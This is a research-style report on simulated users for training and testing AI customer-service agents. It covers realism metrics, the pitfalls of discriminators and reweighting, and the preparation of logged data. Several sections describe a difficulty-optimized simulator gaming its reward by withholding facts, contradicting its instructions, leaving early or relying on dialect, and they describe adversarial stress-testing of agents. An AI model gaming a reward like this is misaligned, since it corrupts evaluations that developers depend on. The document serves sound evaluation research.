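# Keeping simulated users realistic when they are optimized to be difficult

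## What simulated users are for, and what happens when they are made harder

A user simulator is a program that plays the part of a person talking to an AI system. It is nearly always a large language model instructed to behave as a customer. Developers use simulators to train and test *agents*, which here means AI systems that talk with a user and call software tools on the user's behalf, for example to rebook a flight or refund an order. An agent in training may go through many thousands of conversations, and few developers can pay people to hold them all. *UserBench* (2025), a practice environment for such agents, gives the usual reason for simulating users, which is that it allows interactive training and evaluation without human annotators.

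By default, simulators play unusually pleasant customers, and an agent that does well with them may do worse with real people. Developers therefore make the simulator harder, sometimes by writing difficult behavior into it and sometimes by optimizing it until the agent fails. A simulator optimized this way is a *hardened simulator*. But optimization tends to produce customers unlike any real ones, and an agent's failure with such a customer is weak evidence about how it will treat a real one.

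### One conversation, from hidden goal to database check

Much of this work builds on *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an online shop and an airline. Each task comes with a database, tools for reading and changing it, a written policy the agent must follow, and a *task intent*. The task intent describes what the customer wants and is given to the simulator but not to the agent.

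*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a retail task from a later version of the benchmark. The customer wants a laptop order sent to a New York address, but would rather not spell the address out because the shop has it on file. The customer also wants a different laptop, identified by its item number, and wants to exchange a watch for one with a black dial and a leather strap. The agent knows none of this when the conversation begins. The default simulator, playing the customer, stated all three requests early on. The agent then found the two orders, retrieved the saved address and searched the catalogue for a matching watch, using tool calls that only read the database. It listed the planned changes with their order and item numbers and asked the customer to confirm. After the customer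 said yes, it made the calls that write to the database, changing the address and laptop on one order and the watch on the other.

Nobody grades the conversation itself. When it ends, a script compares the database with the state that the task's author specified in advance. If they match, the agent scores 1, and otherwise 0. (Where the customer has asked for a piece of information, the script also looks for it in the agent's messages.)

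Scoring by script is inexpensive and consistent, but it doesn't show whether the agent or the simulated customer caused an error in the database. If the customer had said that only the laptop needed changing, a competent agent would have left the watch alone and scored 0. *τ-bench* partly acknowledges this problem, listing ambiguous instructions and weak memory and reasoning among the limits of its simulated user. In one of its examples, the customer approves the agent's recommended lamp without checking its features.

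One complete conversation, tool calls included, is a *rollout*, and the 0 or 1 at its end is the *reward*. The average reward over many tasks is the agent's success rate. Language models vary from run to run, though, and a shop wants an agent that handles the same request properly every time. For this *τ-bench* introduced *pass^k*, the estimated probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at a task. If an agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and succeeds in $c$ of them, the estimate is

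$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

Three successes in four attempts give a pass^1 of 0.75, a pass^2 of 0.5 and a pass^4 of zero.

The same rollouts can train the agent. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect successful rollouts and train a model to reproduce the agent's side of them. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own rollouts, and training adjusts its weights to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. Either way, the agent practices only with the kind of customer the simulator plays.

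### How far the default customer is from a person

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks. They measured how the simulators behaved, and did not train one for realism or optimize one for difficulty. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through a crowd-work platform and gave them the task intents. Three separate groups covered all the tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2, which then handled the same tasks with 31 language models as customers. After each conversation, the human customer filled in a survey on whether the agent had succeeded and how the exchange had felt. Most of the models answered the same questions.

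To compare simulators the team built the *User-Sim Index* (USI), which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four concern behavior: communication style, how the customer discloses information, how the customer seeks or gives clarification, and how the customer reacts to errors. Each of these is itself an average over simple counts, such as the share of messages containing a politeness word. For a count with value $M$ for the model and $H$ for people, the score is

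$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100,$$

which reaches 100 when the two agree. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which works out at about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, against 29.0% of people's, and that works out at about 7.

For the fifth score, tasks are sorted into five bands of difficulty. The score measures how much the agent's success rate with the simulator differs from its success rate with people in each band. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match the human ones. A group of human customers scored against the others reached 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. Stronger models were not always better at simulating customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, and the much later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

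The transcripts show where points are lost. One participant who wanted to return an air purifier was asked for a name and ZIP code, typed only those, and later could not say which order it was. That conversation took eight customer turns. On the same task, GPT-4o answered in full sentences, volunteered that it did not remember the order number, thanked the agent, and finished in three turns. When an agent pulled up the wrong airline reservation, the human customer repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologized and suggested something else the agent could do.

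Customers like that make the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues also compared simulated users with real users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail tasks. They found that the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

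A simulator can lower an agent's success rate because it plays a customer badly, not because it is more realistic. Four of the 31 simulators were specialized models, fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behavior, and the agent succeeded less often with all four than with people. Yet their USI scores were between 46.9 and 67.2, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success to the models' trouble following complicated role-playing instructions. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

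Asking for realism did not work either. The team wrote GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings, telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, politeness fell toward the human level, but the share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Signs of emotion became rarer, and the USI dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. This test covered only one prompt and one model, so it doesn't rule out prompting, but it shows that correcting one habit can disturb another.

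The study has limits that affect any reuse of its index. The participants were role-playing assigned tasks, all in one country and mostly in English. The counts are based on word lists and text patterns, and the "reaction to errors" score includes every customer message, whether or not the agent had just made an error. The study also gives reason to doubt the reward, because people judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the script had scored 0. If the script is wrong about failure that often, a simulator optimized to produce zeros will produce some in conversations that customers would consider successful.

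### Writing difficult customers by hand

The simplest way to make a simulated user harder is to decide in advance what difficult customers do. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes four such behaviors from marketing research and chat logs, and does not optimize the simulator against the agent. The simulated customers ask for services the agent's tools cannot provide, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option. They also digress into personal chat and complain if the agent ignores it, get angry when the agent fails or takes too long, or send fragments like "Book train, 2".

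This simulator differs from others in how it checks that the customer conveys the whole task intent. A tracker splits the intent into sub-goals and records which ones the customer has conveyed. If the simulator tries to end the conversation early, the tracker makes it deliver the rest. A separate check discards any rollout in which the customer still left out something essential, and the simulator tries again. This report calls the share of sub-goals that the customer conveys *coverage of the intent*. The simulator's design keeps coverage close to complete, so if the agent fails, a missing fact is unlikely to be the reason.

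Agents still did worse, especially with wandering customers, who caused an average relative drop of 29.1% across τ-bench and MultiWOZ, an older collection of booking dialogues. On MultiWOZ, the open model Qwen3-235B's success rate fell from 77.8% with cooperative customers to 57.3% with wandering ones, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 92.7% to 89.3%. Angry customers did less harm, partly by making agents apologize far more often, which left fewer of each conversation's 30 steps for the task.

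Shim and colleagues also give the best argument for training on such customers. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, only on successful conversations with cooperative customers. It succeeded 91.6% of the time with cooperative customers, but 73.0% with those who sent fragments and 61.2% with those who asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult customers to the training data raised the last two rates to 78.4% and 85.7%, and the rate with cooperative customers rose slightly to 93.5%.

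The evidence for realism is weaker. Nine annotators preferred the new simulator's conversations about 70% of the time over those of a simulator that had only a prompt describing the same behaviors. No real customers took part in the comparison, so it only ranks one simulator against another.

He, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, made simulated customers difficult by changing the internal activations of the model that plays them, Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote pairs of replies that differed only in how strongly they showed a trait, such as impatience, and ran both through the model. The average difference between the activations on the two sides gives a direction for the trait, and four pairs were enough to find it. Adding a multiple of that direction to the activations during a conversation makes the customer more impatient, with no further training. They did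 the same for confusion, skepticism and incoherence, and created τ-Trait by applying the results to τ-bench tasks and two new domains. Agents' performance fell by between 4% and 20% on average, and by 46% in the worst case. "Realism" in this study means that judges could see the intended trait in the text. The study did not test whether impatient people write that way.

Frontier models are still fragile in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which gives the simulated customer an emotional state, and they remain fragile when a second model plays the customer. Agents trained on these customers also improved on τ-bench and τ-Trait, although every customer in those tests was simulated too.

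### When the optimizer picks the difficulty

A hand-written list includes only what its writers thought of, so it may miss weaknesses peculiar to a particular agent. Developers can search for these weaknesses by optimizing the simulator. They reverse the agent's reward, so that the simulator scores 1 whenever the agent scores 0, and then improve the simulator against that score, for example by rewriting its instructions over many rounds or training its weights with reinforcement learning.

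That score doesn't require the customer to be plausible, and there are much easier ways to get a wrong database than finding a real weakness in the agent. The simulated customer can refuse to give an account number that the task intent supplies, so the agent never finds the order. It can ask for an exchange and settle for a refund halfway through, even though the script still calls for an exchange. Or it can contradict its instructions, insisting on the 55-inch television when they say 65. Without pressure toward ordinary speech, the simulator can also drift into reciting its instructions or piling up conditions like a test script, and an agent trained on the result practices on messages no customer would send.

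A conversation has *validity* if it meets the conditions a study sets on goal, facts and behavior, so that a failure can fairly count against the agent. Simulated customers can often break such conditions even when nobody has optimized them against an agent. Xie and colleagues, whose own method searches for difficult customers under a validity check, audited 872 τ-Trait conversations, 218 for each trait. In 244 of them (28.0%), the simulated user made at least one task-critical error.

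| Error by the simulated user | Conversations | Share of 872 |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts an explicit requirement of the task ("missing constraint") | 156 | 17.9% |
| Breaks the conversation's structure | 94 | 10.8% |
| Asserts facts the task does not support ("ungrounded reference") | 27 | 3.1% |
| At least one of these | 244 | 28.0% |

Some conversations had more than one error, which is why the rows add up to more than 244. The most common label, constraint violation, is narrower than its name suggests. Under the rubric that Xie and colleagues print, it applies when the customer says something incompatible with the task, for example that a lamp is the only item to exchange when the instructions list two. Merely forgetting to mention something doesn't count. Breaks in structure include speaking the agent's lines and mentioning "the scenario".

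The 28.0% is a share of all conversations, including successful ones, so it does not mean that the simulator caused 28% of the failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 conversations with ordinary simulated customers and in 45 of 100 with impatient ones. The audit found simulator errors in about 26 of every 100 impatient conversations. The 15 lost successes might all be among those 26, or hardly any of them might. The simulated user almost certainly caused some of τ-Trait's measured failures, but the published drop alone does not show how many. The audit also did not include the same model without the added traits, so it is unknown how many errors came from the steering and how many from a small model losing track of its instructions. He and colleagues had checked that GPT-4o as the agent scored about as well with Llama-3.1-8B as the customer as with GPT-4o as the customer (55.0% against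 60.4% in retail, for instance). However, similar success rates are a poor test of validity, since they reveal little about why the remaining conversations failed.

τ-Trait's simulator had nothing to gain from these errors. A hardened simulator does, because every one that spoils the database raises its score, and the optimizer will keep whatever works.

Simulated users can be useful without copying people perfectly. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that an assistant trained with imperfect simulated users learned strategies that also worked with real participants. The participants also answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, which the study's simple model of impatience was not built to capture. So some departures from human behavior are harmless, but developers need a way to limit the harmful ones as they make the simulator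 more difficult.

### Difficulty plus a realism term

The usual way to write this down is to pay the simulator for both things at once. Let $x$ be a rollout between simulator $S$ and agent $A$, let $r(x)$ be the agent's reward, and let $H(x)$ be a *realism term*: any quantity that goes up when the simulated user behaves like a person, or down when it does not. The simulator then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim(S,A)}\big[\,(1-r(x)) + \lambda\,H(x)\,\big],$$

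where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts against difficulty. At $\lambda=0$ the simulator is free to cheat in all the ways described above. With a very large $\lambda$ it has little reason to be difficult at all.

Between these extremes, the simulator can give up some realism to make the agent fail. Suppose $H$ runs from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A barely human customer ($H=0.2$) who makes the agent fail scores 1.1, while an entirely convincing one whom the agent serves correctly scores 0.5, so optimization favors the first. At $\lambda=2$, the convincing customer scores higher, 2.0 against 1.4. Whether the sum keeps customers realistic also depends on what $H$ measures and how easily the simulator can raise it without becoming more human.

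Developers have four main ways to keep a simulator realistic. They can take the user's goals and facts from logged conversations, which limits the simulator to tasks that real users brought and details they had. They can train a *discriminator*, a classifier that tells real user conversations from simulated ones, and reward the simulator for conversations it classifies as real. They can start from a *base user model*, ideally one fine-tuned on real users' messages, and penalize the simulator for its *KL divergence* from that model, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Or they can prompt a second language model, an *LLM judge*, to score each conversation for human-likeness or validity and add that score to the simulator's reward.

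## Deciding what a realistic difficult user is

All four methods need a target, and "realistic" can mean three things. It can mean *plausibility*, where each simulated conversation could have come from a real person. It can mean *frequency*, where difficult users appear as often in simulation as in life. It can also mean that the simulated user wants something that real users want. Developers have to choose among these before training, because a simulator optimized to be difficult cannot satisfy all three.

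A simulated user can sound convincing and still have the wrong goal. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes simulated users that were altered on purpose. One keeps a real user's opening message but then steers the conversation toward a different document, such as a case-analysis report instead of a court petition. The way that user writes may not reveal the change. Hand-written benchmarks have a milder version of the problem. In one τ-bench task that Seshadri and colleagues reprint, the customer has just won a lottery and wants every item upgraded to the most expensive option, with the shoes kept in the same size. A real person could phrase the request the same way, but probably few shops have ever received one like it.

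A simulator can also match the frequency of real users' broad habits relatively well when hardly any of its individual conversations are plausible. Two studies of HumanLM-opinion, a small specialized model, show this, though neither optimized a simulator for difficulty. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe how the user behaved in each conversation, sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. The real conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. On coding tasks, HumanLM-opinion was practically tied for closest to real users among 24 simulators, though it was still almost nine times as far from them as a second sample of real users was. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And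 Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on WildChat goals with three detectors of machine-written text. Only 1.4% of its conversations passed for human with even one detector. The two results are not directly comparable, because the studies used different prompts and tasks and the behavior descriptions leave out wording by design.

A hardened simulator can't match how often difficult users occur in practice. It produces them more often than a shop would meet them, so that testers can find failures without running thousands of easy conversations. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) acknowledge this in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, describing their method as close to a worst-case search. Their simulator, StressSim, optimizes difficulty and relies on language-model judges to check realism. For each task,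 it rewrites the simulated user's instructions over several rounds, keeping versions that make the agent fail while the user still pursues the assigned goal and conveys everything the agent needs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the agent, pass^4 on τ-bench's retail tasks fell from 0.320 to 0.100. The drop shows that the agent is fragile, but not how often a shop's customers would make it fail.

### A perfect copy that scores 0.048

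Not requiring the simulator to match how often difficult conversations occur causes trouble when the realism term comes from a discriminator. Suppose difficult conversations make up 5% of a company's logs, and the simulator produces only difficult conversations. Each is a perfect copy of a real one, and the kinds of difficulty appear in the same proportions as in the logs. This is close to the best possible simulator of difficult users.

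Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out what the best possible discriminator does when half of its examples are real and half are generated. It gives a conversation $x$ the probability

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)+p_{\text{sim}}(x)}$$

of being real, where $p_{\text{real}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{sim}}(x)$ are the frequencies of $x$ in the logs and in the simulator's output. If $x$ makes up a share $s$ of all difficult conversations, it makes up $0.05s$ of the logs and $s$ of the simulator's output, so

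$$D^*(x)=\frac{0.05s}{0.05s+s}=\frac{0.05}{1.05}\approx 0.048.$$

The share $s$ cancels out, and every conversation gets the same low score. That score is correct, because among 100 real and 100 simulated conversations, 105 are difficult and only 5 of those are real.

Gul and colleagues turn the discriminator's output into a reward of 1 if it is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, a perfect simulator and gibberish both get a reward of 0, so the realism term no longer distinguishes them during training. Gul and colleagues did not have to solve this problem because they train their simulator, UserLM-2.0, to be realistic and to convey its task, with no reward for making the agent fail. A developer who added such a reward to their method would have to solve it.

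Making the simulator difficult only part of the time doesn't help much. If a share $q$ of its conversations is difficult, each of those scores $0.05/(0.05+q)$, which is above 0.5 only when $q$ is below 5%. Goodfellow and colleagues prove more generally that, against the best discriminator, the generator does best only by reproducing the real distribution exactly, including its frequencies. Discriminators in practice are imperfect and would accept some of these difficult conversations as real, but the problem gets worse as the discriminator improves.

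### Ways out, and what they cost in data

The most direct remedy is to compare the simulator only with difficult real conversations, so that a perfect copy scores 0.5, which is the threshold. But those conversations have to be found. Gul and colleagues set aside 3,200 real conversations to train their discriminator. If 5% of real conversations are difficult, collecting 3,200 difficult ones means sorting through 64,000. Sorting them also requires a definition of difficulty. Agent failure is not an adequate one, because an agent can fail through its own fault alone. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations between people and an agent, and blamed the agent alone for about a quarter of them. The problem can also return on a smaller scale. If optimization pushes the simulator toward the hardest tenth of the difficult conversations, the score drops to 0.1/1.1, or 0.09.

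Another option is to condition the discriminator on the goal and on what the agent has done, so that it compares users in the same situation. Furious messages may be rare in the logs as a whole but common just after an agent has cancelled the wrong order. If 40% of real customers are furious at that point and the simulated customer always is, the score is 0.4/1.4, or 0.29, which is much higher than 0.048 but still below 0.5.

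Gul and colleagues already condition on the goal, pairing one real and one simulated conversation for each task intent. But they had to hide the agent's messages from the discriminator, because the assistants in the logs wrote differently from the one in training, and that difference let the discriminator separate real from simulated conversations perfectly. Conditioning on the agent's behavior therefore requires logs of real people talking to the same agent, with enough examples of each situation. Those logs also go out of date as the agent changes during training.

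A developer can instead reweight the *reference corpus*, the real conversations used to measure realism. If the simulator should be difficult half the time, the developer can count each difficult real conversation 10 times and each ordinary one 0.53 times. Difficult conversations then make up half of the weighted corpus, and faithful copies of either kind score 0.5. This method uses every conversation, but each one needs a label, and a small group has half the total weight. The standard formula for effective sample size is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of each conversation. For 3,200 conversations weighted this way, the effective sample size is about 610.

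Weights can also convert results from a hardened simulator into an estimate for ordinary user traffic. Researchers who test self-driving cars do this routinely. *TeraSim* (2025), which presents a traffic simulator, notes that predefined hard scenarios cannot give a real-world crash rate because they don't occur with natural frequency. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) makes dangerous maneuvers by another vehicle more likely, then weights each test by the ratio of its natural probability to its probability under the test conditions, which gives an unbiased estimate of the crash rate.

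Suppose an agent fails in 60% of difficult conversations and 10% of ordinary ones. A simulator that is difficult half the time will show a failure rate of 35%. Difficult conversations are ten times too common in it, so they get a weight of 0.1, and ordinary ones get 1.9. The corrected rate is

$$0.5\times0.6\times0.1+0.5\times0.1\times1.9=0.125,$$

the same 12.5% that real traffic would show. A simulator that is never ordinary cannot be corrected like this, since no weight will recover failures in conversations it never held.

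This is harder with language than with traffic. The driving researchers have a model of natural traffic that they validated against real crash rates. Even so, the method breaks down when a scenario has many variables. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) addresses this by changing the probabilities of only the critical variables and keeping the natural probabilities for the rest. For a simulated customer, that might mean changing how often the customer withholds an order number and leaving the wording to a base user model.

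The last remedy is to require a minimum of plausibility and pay nothing for exceeding it. With a threshold $t$, a conversation passes if

$$\frac{p_{\text{sim}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)}<\frac{1-t}{t}.$$

At $t=0.5$, the simulator cannot produce any conversation more often than real users do. Lowering $t$ to just under 0.048 lets it produce a conversation up to 20 times as often as real users do, which is the ratio the example requires.

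*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) gives this idea a theoretical basis. The paper is about adapting classifiers to new data, but the difficulty is similar. If the training images are half dogs and half cats, and the new images are a quarter dogs, forcing the two sets to match means treating some cats as dogs, so accuracy on the new images can't exceed 75%. The paper bounds the ratio between the two distributions instead of making them equal. For the 5% example, its formula gives a bound of 20.

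The bound also limits how rare a behavior the simulator can specialize in. With a bound of 20, it cannot specialize entirely in a behavior that fewer than 5% of users show. Specializing in a habit of one user in a thousand would take a bound of 1,000, and a discriminator would have to learn that habit from about three examples among 3,200 real conversations. *Adversarial Support Alignment* (Tong, Garipov and colleagues, 2022) drops the bound and matches only which outcomes are possible, regardless of how often they occur. However, logs are poor evidence of what is possible, because a behavior that never appears in 3,200 conversations could still belong to almost one user in a thousand.

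For training a hardened simulator, a minimum seems to fit best, because it limits how far the optimizer can go without fixing the share of difficult users in advance. StressSim already uses something like a minimum. Its judges decide only whether a user is natural or not, so a user who passes gains nothing by becoming more natural. The judges don't see how often anything happens in the logs, so they avoid the 0.048 problem and need no real conversations. But their idea of a natural customer comes from a language model and isn't checked against actual customers.

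### Whose behavior counts as real

Choosing a reference corpus also means choosing people, and *Lost in Simulation* has the best evidence that this choice matters. Seshadri and colleagues neither trained a simulator for realism nor optimized one for difficulty. The agent was always GPT-4o, and its success rate on the full set of retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on the simulator model. For the human comparison, they chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They recruited about 40 people for most groups and gave each person four tasks.

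| Participants | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% |
| India, ages 18–34 | 46.2% |
| Kenya, ages 18–34 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria, ages 18–34 | 43.7% |

The gap between American dialects remained statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 participants. The differences between countries were not significant, but the groups were too small to rule out real differences.

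Because of the dialect gap, a simulator optimized to be difficult might end up relying on dialect. Real customers write in African American Vernacular English, and the agent does worse with them, so a simulator that adopted the dialect could satisfy both its realism term and its difficulty reward. Practice with such conversations could well help the agent, but a report that it "struggles with difficult users" would conceal that it struggles with ordinary users who speak a particular dialect.

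There is also no average human for a simulated user to match. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use fewer polite phrases, the agent's results moved closer to its results with Indian, Kenyan and African American participants and further from its results with Nigerian and white American participants. The shifts were only a few percentage points on 18 tasks, so some may be noise.

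Paid participants also have a drawback because they are acting. Seshadri and colleagues read failed conversations and found the user at fault in 62.2% of those with human users, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. Some of the human errors are surely realistic, since customers do forget things and misunderstand questions. But participants can also misread the card that describes their goal, a mistake real customers can't make. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) warned that hired people may not share real users' intentions and motivations. As a compromise, *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop, Toward User-Oriented Agents* (2020) suggests observing what real users do, such as changing a detail halfway through, and including it in the paid participants' instructions.

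People in real logs aren't acting, but public logs are mostly of conversations with chatbots. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations recorded. The service ran on Hugging Face, a site for people who work with machine learning, and required no login. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) infers that WildChat's users were probably more technical than most people and notes that heavy users dominate the data. The later data also contain huge spikes in daily traffic, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) discards everything from September 2024 onward to avoid most of the activity that wasn't really conversation.

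Even a clean sample of chatbot users would be a doubtful guide to how customers behave. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem or a script has no account to verify and no refund at stake, and is rarely told that company policy forbids the request, but these are the situations in which shop customers become difficult.

UserLM-8B, a simulator trained on WildChat, shows that a good score in one setting may mean little in the other. It was the closest to real users on writing tasks among the 24 simulators Mehri and colleagues tested, perhaps partly because their test data overlapped with its training data. On τ-bench, its User-Sim Index was 62.0, well short of the best. Zhou and colleagues found that it used 4.8 names, numbers and other identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and expressed certainty in 10.6% of messages, compared with 1.0% for people. The change of population may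 explain only part of the drop, since UserLM-8B also has trouble with role-playing instructions.

### Users who leave no record

Some of the most difficult users are missing from every log because they gave up before writing anything. A customer who opens a chat, sees that a bot is answering and closes the window leaves nothing for a simulator to imitate.

Other users give up without leaving a clear record of it. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) studied customers who type a question while waiting for a human agent and then leave without closing the chat. One American telecom company's records showed 5.1% of customers abandoning the queue, but a classifier trained on hand-labelled transcripts estimated the true figure at 17.7%. Those customers were waiting for people in 2017, and an AI agent answers at once, so the rate won't carry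 over. Records of AI chats may still miss abandonment, though, because a customer who got an answer and one who had already left can look identical afterwards. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) found the same ambiguity in chatbot logs. Of 67 conversations in which people asked an AI for buying advice, 49 had no relevant follow-up from the user, and none showed whether the person bought anything.

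Preparing the data can remove even more of these people. Gul and colleagues drop conversations with only one user message, which makes sense for a simulator of longer exchanges but also excludes anyone who left after a bad first answer. They then extract each task intent from the conversation itself. If a customer means to return two items but gives up after asking about the first, the extracted intent will mention only one item, and the customer will appear to have conveyed everything. A discriminator trained on such pairs learns that real users always finish what they came to say. Simulators may already lean that way. *Wrong Together* (2026) cites work by Chen that found a "disengagement deficit" across model families.

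To include these users, a developer has to look at data outside the transcripts, such as the number of chats opened but never used, or records of customers who phoned about the same order an hour later. The developer must also decide what an agent has to do wrong before a simulated user may leave. If a hardened simulator can leave at any time, leaving is the easiest way for it to make every agent fail.

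## Taking the user's goals and facts from logged conversations

Developers can prevent some of these shortcuts by taking the simulated user's goal from a real person's conversation and setting it before they optimize anything. They usually first filter the logs, then remove personal data, extract a task intent from each conversation, split the intent into sub-goals, describe how the person behaved, and set some conversations aside for testing. They then lock the goal and the facts so that optimization can change only the simulated user's manner. These steps come from several projects, most of which did not try to make the user difficult.

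### Filtering three million conversations

The best-documented example is UserLM-2.0, which Gul and colleagues trained without a reward for difficulty. They started with the 3,199,860 conversations in the non-toxic part of WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release of the WildChat logs, and kept 199,249, or about 6%.

They dropped conversations that had only one user message or were not in English. They also dropped a conversation if at least 50 others began with the same seven words and at least 15 with the same twelve. They removed conversations whose first message contained labels like "User:" and "Assistant:", because some users had pasted in whole earlier chats. Because of one prolific user, they also removed every conversation mentioning four characters from the game *Doki Doki Literature Club*.

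Repeated openings probably account for much of the loss. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) applied a seven-word rule to the same release, which alone cut 1,016,665 English conversations to 247,830. A rule about openings can still miss a script that varies its first line. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) removed 5,777 accounts from an earlier release by looking for 120-character stretches of text that recur across one account's messages.

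These thresholds suit a public chatbot. In a shop's logs, fifty customers may well open with the same seven words because they all want to know where their order is, and a filter copied from WildChat could delete their conversations.

### Personal data in the facts and in the wording

WildChat's makers automatically removed personal data before release. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) then ran a stronger detector on a sample, and it flagged personal information in over 70% of queries. That figure overstates the harm, because the detector also flagged names in stories and mistook bits of code for web addresses. But almost 15% of queries mentioned something sensitive that such detectors don't look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild*, WildChat's makers removed more data after researchers notified them.

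Deleting personal data from customer-service logs can make the task impossible to complete, because a simulated customer without a name, ZIP code or order number can't get past the agent's identity check. The developer has to substitute invented values and put the same ones in the test database.

Substitution leaves the user's phrasing unchanged. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated traits such as their age, gender or religion, then asked a language model to guess the writers' demographics from the rest. It scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender on F1, a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 when every guess is right. The guesses relied partly on stereotypes, and the model misclassified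 half of the women as men. Still, this is a problem for user simulation, because a realistic simulator has to copy the habits of phrasing that reveal personal traits.

A simulator fine-tuned on logs may also memorize private text and repeat it, a risk that Gul and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) considers an attacker who can query a model fine-tuned on conversations, see the probabilities it assigns to words, and use them to try to recover details about a particular person in the training data. A simulated customer might reveal such details without an attack, because agents routinely ask for names and addresses and the simulator has to provide them.

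### Two versions of the intent

Gul and colleagues had a language model write a task intent for each of the 199,249 conversations. The model read only the user's messages, because text from the assistant's replies could otherwise end up in the user's goal. The intents deliberately include little detail. In one example from their prompt, a person asks for topics for a cybersecurity workshop, then asks what 1% of 40 million is, then asks for a strategy for a company that sells to governments, but the intent mentions only the workshop.

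They took this approach from Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, who trained the earlier UserLM-8B. Without an intent, Naous and colleagues could not direct the simulator toward a task. With an intent containing every detail, the simulator just repeated it. A short statement of the overall goal avoided both problems and still helped the simulator predict what people would write. On PRISM, a set of 8,011 conversations outside the training data, it cut UserLM-8B's perplexity from 14.92 to 7.42. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.)

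A thin intent is hard to score, though, because "plan a workshop" doesn't specify what the user has to convey. Gul and colleagues therefore made a second version of the intent for the conversations reserved for reinforcement learning and testing. A GPT model first listed the user's specific sub-goals, then rewrote the list so that someone who knew only the thin intent could plausibly reach every item. In another of their examples, a user asks whether allertine and other antihistamines cause weight gain, and how much weight they would lose by cutting out sugar. The first list includes the drug names, but the rewritten one might mention only "certain medications", since it would be unfair to penalize a simulator for omitting a drug that isn't in its instructions.

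During training, the simulator receives only the thin intent, and an LLM judge counts how many items on the longer list the simulated user conveyed. If the simulator had the longer list, it could paste it into the first message and get full coverage. Every conversation about that task would then read much the same, and the agent would never have to ask for anything. Copying the thin intent earns little reward, so the simulator does better by working out what a person with that goal would ask for. A separate check cancels the whole reward if the simulated user repeats its instructions nearly word for word.

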